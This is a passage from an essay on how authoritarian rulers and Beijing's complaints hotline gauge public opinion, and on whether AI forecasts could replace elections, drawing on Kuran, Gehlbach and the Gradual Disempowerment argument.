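Many governments already have to judge public opinion without free elections. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that dictators can command praise but can't tell whether people mean it. The Roman emperor Nero, for example, was proud of his lyre playing. He concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music after Greek cities began sending him every lyre prize from their music contests and dinner guests begged him to sing.

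The dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think, so gaining power also gives him more reason to be afraid. In December 1989, a crowd assembled by party officials jeered the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu during a speech, and he was dead within four days.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains how people throughout a country can misjudge what their fellow citizens think. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view, which he defines as the position one would take in a secret ballot. In his model, each person weighs the social rewards of joining a side, which grow with the number of people already on it, against the discomfort of hiding what she thinks.

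Suppose 10% of citizens openly oppose the ruler whatever happens. Another 20% will join them once open opposition reaches 12%, and the remaining 70% will join once it reaches 30%. Opposition could stay at 10% for years. But if a minor scandal leads 2% of citizens, all from the second group, to speak out, opposition reaches 12% and the rest of that group joins. That brings opposition to 30%, and then everyone else joins.

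Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Nobody measured private opinion at the time, so the theory is hard to test, but it explains why people with such different interests made the same mistake. A language model trained on what Iranians said in public would probably have made it too.

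Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, model a ruler who doesn't know whether he is popular and must decide whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising keeps him in power but is expensive. Suppose there is initially a 40% chance he is popular, and people always cheer a popular ruler. If they cheer an unpopular one only 10% of the time, cheering raises the chance he is popular to 87%. If fear makes them cheer an unpopular ruler 80% of the time, cheering raises that chance only to 45%.

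The ruler's opponents hear the same cheers he does. Suppose they will challenge him unless they think he is at least 70% likely to be popular. If he doesn't mobilise, they challenge him, and he has a 45% chance of surviving. He can improve his chances by holding a partly rigged election. Under the design that is best for him, a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins 36% of the time. A win then raises his opponents' estimate of the chance that he is popular to exactly 70%, which is enough to deter a challenge, and his overall chance of survival rises to 65%.

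The election helps the incumbent only because he might lose it. A private forecast could tell him when to mobilise, but if he published a forecast showing he was popular, his opponents would have little reason to believe it.

### Beijing's complaints hotline

China's leaders also need to know how local officials treat the public. In 2017 a Beijing resident called the city's 12345 hotline repeatedly for two weeks about a blocked storm drain. Officials cleared it only after her complaint spread on social media. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) explains that each office could safely claim the job belonged to another because the city's leaders had no easy way to check.

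In January 2019 the city began to rank its 333 lowest-level governments, which run townships and urban neighbourhoods, by how they handled complaints:

1. A resident calls the hotline or uses an app, and the call centre sends the case to the local government responsible.
2. The call centre later phones a random selection of these residents. Zhang, Zhai and Li (2023), in *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness*, give its three yes-or-no questions, which ask whether the government responded, whether it resolved the problem and whether the caller is satisfied.
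3. Each local government's monthly score is the average of the three percentages. In an example from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"*, a township with rates of 100%, 83.2% and 80.5% scores 87.9.
4. At a monthly meeting, the city's political leader announces the ten highest scores and the ten lowest. Leaders of the lowest-scoring governments have to explain their problems in front of their colleagues.

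Service seems to have improved a great deal. According to Li and colleagues, the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to fewer than five by the end of 2022. Officials also began to look for problems before people complained. One district inspected air-conditioner drains in June so that fewer people would call about them in July, an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024) reports that over six years the resolution rate rose from 53% to 97% and satisfaction rose from 65% to 97.3%.

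These figures come from the government whose work they describe. Wenzhao Li of Renmin University co-wrote all three academic studies, and the 2026 study relied on insider access. None of the studies compares the ratings with an independent record of whether the drains stayed clear.

The scoring also lets officials make up for unfinished repairs by treating callers well. An office that responds to everyone, solves 60% of problems and satisfies 90% of callers scores 83.3, the same as one that responds to everyone, solves 80% and satisfies 70%.

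Li and colleagues warn that officials may choose quick fixes that close a case within the seven-day limit without dealing with its cause, though they don't measure how often this happens. A 2026 article on the People's Daily website makes a similar complaint about hotlines across China, reporting that some places score officials on how well they handled each case but not on whether the same problem became rarer. In *Mechanical Responsiveness*, Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025) studied a related system for online petitions and found that local officials under pressure from above often dealt with demands only "performatively", to satisfy their superiors.

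There is better evidence that officials adjust their effort to their rank. Wei and colleagues compared local governments just above and just below the cutoffs for the lists of the best and the worst. Governments that narrowly made the best list improved less the next month than those that narrowly missed it, while governments that narrowly fell onto the worst list improved more than those that narrowly avoided it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the whole ranking, but luck could explain part of their result, since an unusually good month tends to be followed by an ordinary one.

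The city now has excellent data for predicting satisfaction. *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025) counts 24.2 million requests in 2024. That year the hotline tried out a robot that makes the follow-up calls (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024). If the city went further and replaced the calls with predictions, offices would get credit for whatever used to please callers, and nobody would notice when it stopped pleasing them.

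The hotline was least useful when residents objected to something that local officials could not change. In autumn 2022 callers complained about Covid lockdowns and access to medical care, and neighbourhood offices had no power over either. *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) describes the result as "responsibility without accountability for the central government". Residents help the leadership discipline its subordinates but have no way to hold it to account.

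### What a vote does besides measure opinion

A vote can remove a mayor, but an accurate forecast that she would lose leaves her in office. The city could pass a law requiring her to leave when her predicted approval falls below 50%, but whoever chose the model's data and questions could then decide who governs. Politicians rig elections too, but observers from each party can watch people count ballots, and very few of them could check a language model.

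A vote also produces fresh data. Suppose opinion on some issue drifts at random, typically by 2 points a year, and is as likely to move up as down. Some of these movements cancel out, so the typical error of a forecast that nobody has updated grows with the square root of time:

typical error = 2 × √(years since the last vote)

The table applies this to a model that predicts 55% support for a policy and was exactly right at the last vote.

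| Years since the last vote | Typical error (points) | Chance that most people now oppose the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Under 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 11% |
| 9 | 6 | 20% |
| 25 | 10 | 31% |

If opinion moved 2 points in the same direction every year, the error would be 8 points after four years and 50 after 25.

Surveys could supply fresh data without a vote, which would slow this decay. But some people don't answer surveys, and pollsters use past election results to correct for their absence. Verasight's synthetic voters also relied on a past result. Polls of competitive Senate races in 2026 leaned too Republican on average, and only the election results showed this. Without further elections, pollsters could repeat such an error for decades. They might not notice even a large one if leaders were acting on the forecasts and the public was following its leaders.

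Finally, a vote binds the loser. Suppose two parties each have a model that gives their own candidate 51%. Neither has a reason to accept the other's forecast, but both can agree before an election that whoever gets more votes will take office. The vote can settle the dispute even if it measures opinion badly, for example because rain kept some people at home.

Some dictators have accepted such results. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who lost the support of important allies and had to step down after losing votes. Kuran's model suggests why a vote can have this effect. A secret ballot lets people oppose the ruler without being the first to say so, and the count shows everyone at once how many others agree. A forecast could do the same only if it was public and people believed it, and no country has tried to transfer power that way.

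### When governments need people less

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system turning hostile. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need them as taxpaying workers, soldiers and officials. Firms likewise need people as employees and customers. As AI systems take over more of this work, institutions can neglect people at less risk to themselves. The paper warns that this slow loss of influence could end in an existential catastrophe, and that preventing it would take international coordination, regulation and new research.

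Forecasts could remove another reason for leaders to listen to residents. Beijing's leaders built up the hotline because they couldn't watch 333 local governments by themselves and needed residents to report problems. If cameras could find every blocked drain and a model could predict who would be angry about it, the leaders would need residents less. The drains might be cleaner than ever, but only as long as the leaders had some other reason to care about them.

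*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, arguing that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That is a large assumption, because people who are losing their jobs can still strike, stop buying things and vote for restrictions, and they might slow the process long before they became powerless.

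History also suggests that being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved and treated them terribly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies look after them fairly well, and they vote in large numbers. If votes can protect people whose work is no longer needed, the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear is less likely in countries that keep real elections. It becomes more likely if governments replace elections with forecasts, because citizens would lose a form of power that doesn't depend on their economic usefulness.

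A defender of forecasts could reply that elections already leave out children, most foreign residents, and the many poorer citizens who don't vote. A mayor who looks only at election results learns nothing about what these people want, whereas a forecast can include them. The Brazilian test offers some support, since a model greatly improved an estimate based on only 13 people, and surveys reach similarly few people from many neglected groups.

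So far, though, the forecasts are least reliable for some of the people they would need to help. The Brazilian models were worse at predicting people without a degree, and Verasight's personas made some of their largest errors on people who had not voted in 2024. More data could reduce these errors, but a mayor would also need a reason to act on what she learned. If a perfect forecast shows that families who never vote want a later bus, she loses nothing at the next election by ignoring it. Making it easier for the parents to vote would give her a reason to act. Their children can't vote, so she might still learn things about what they want from a forecast that she couldn't learn from an election.
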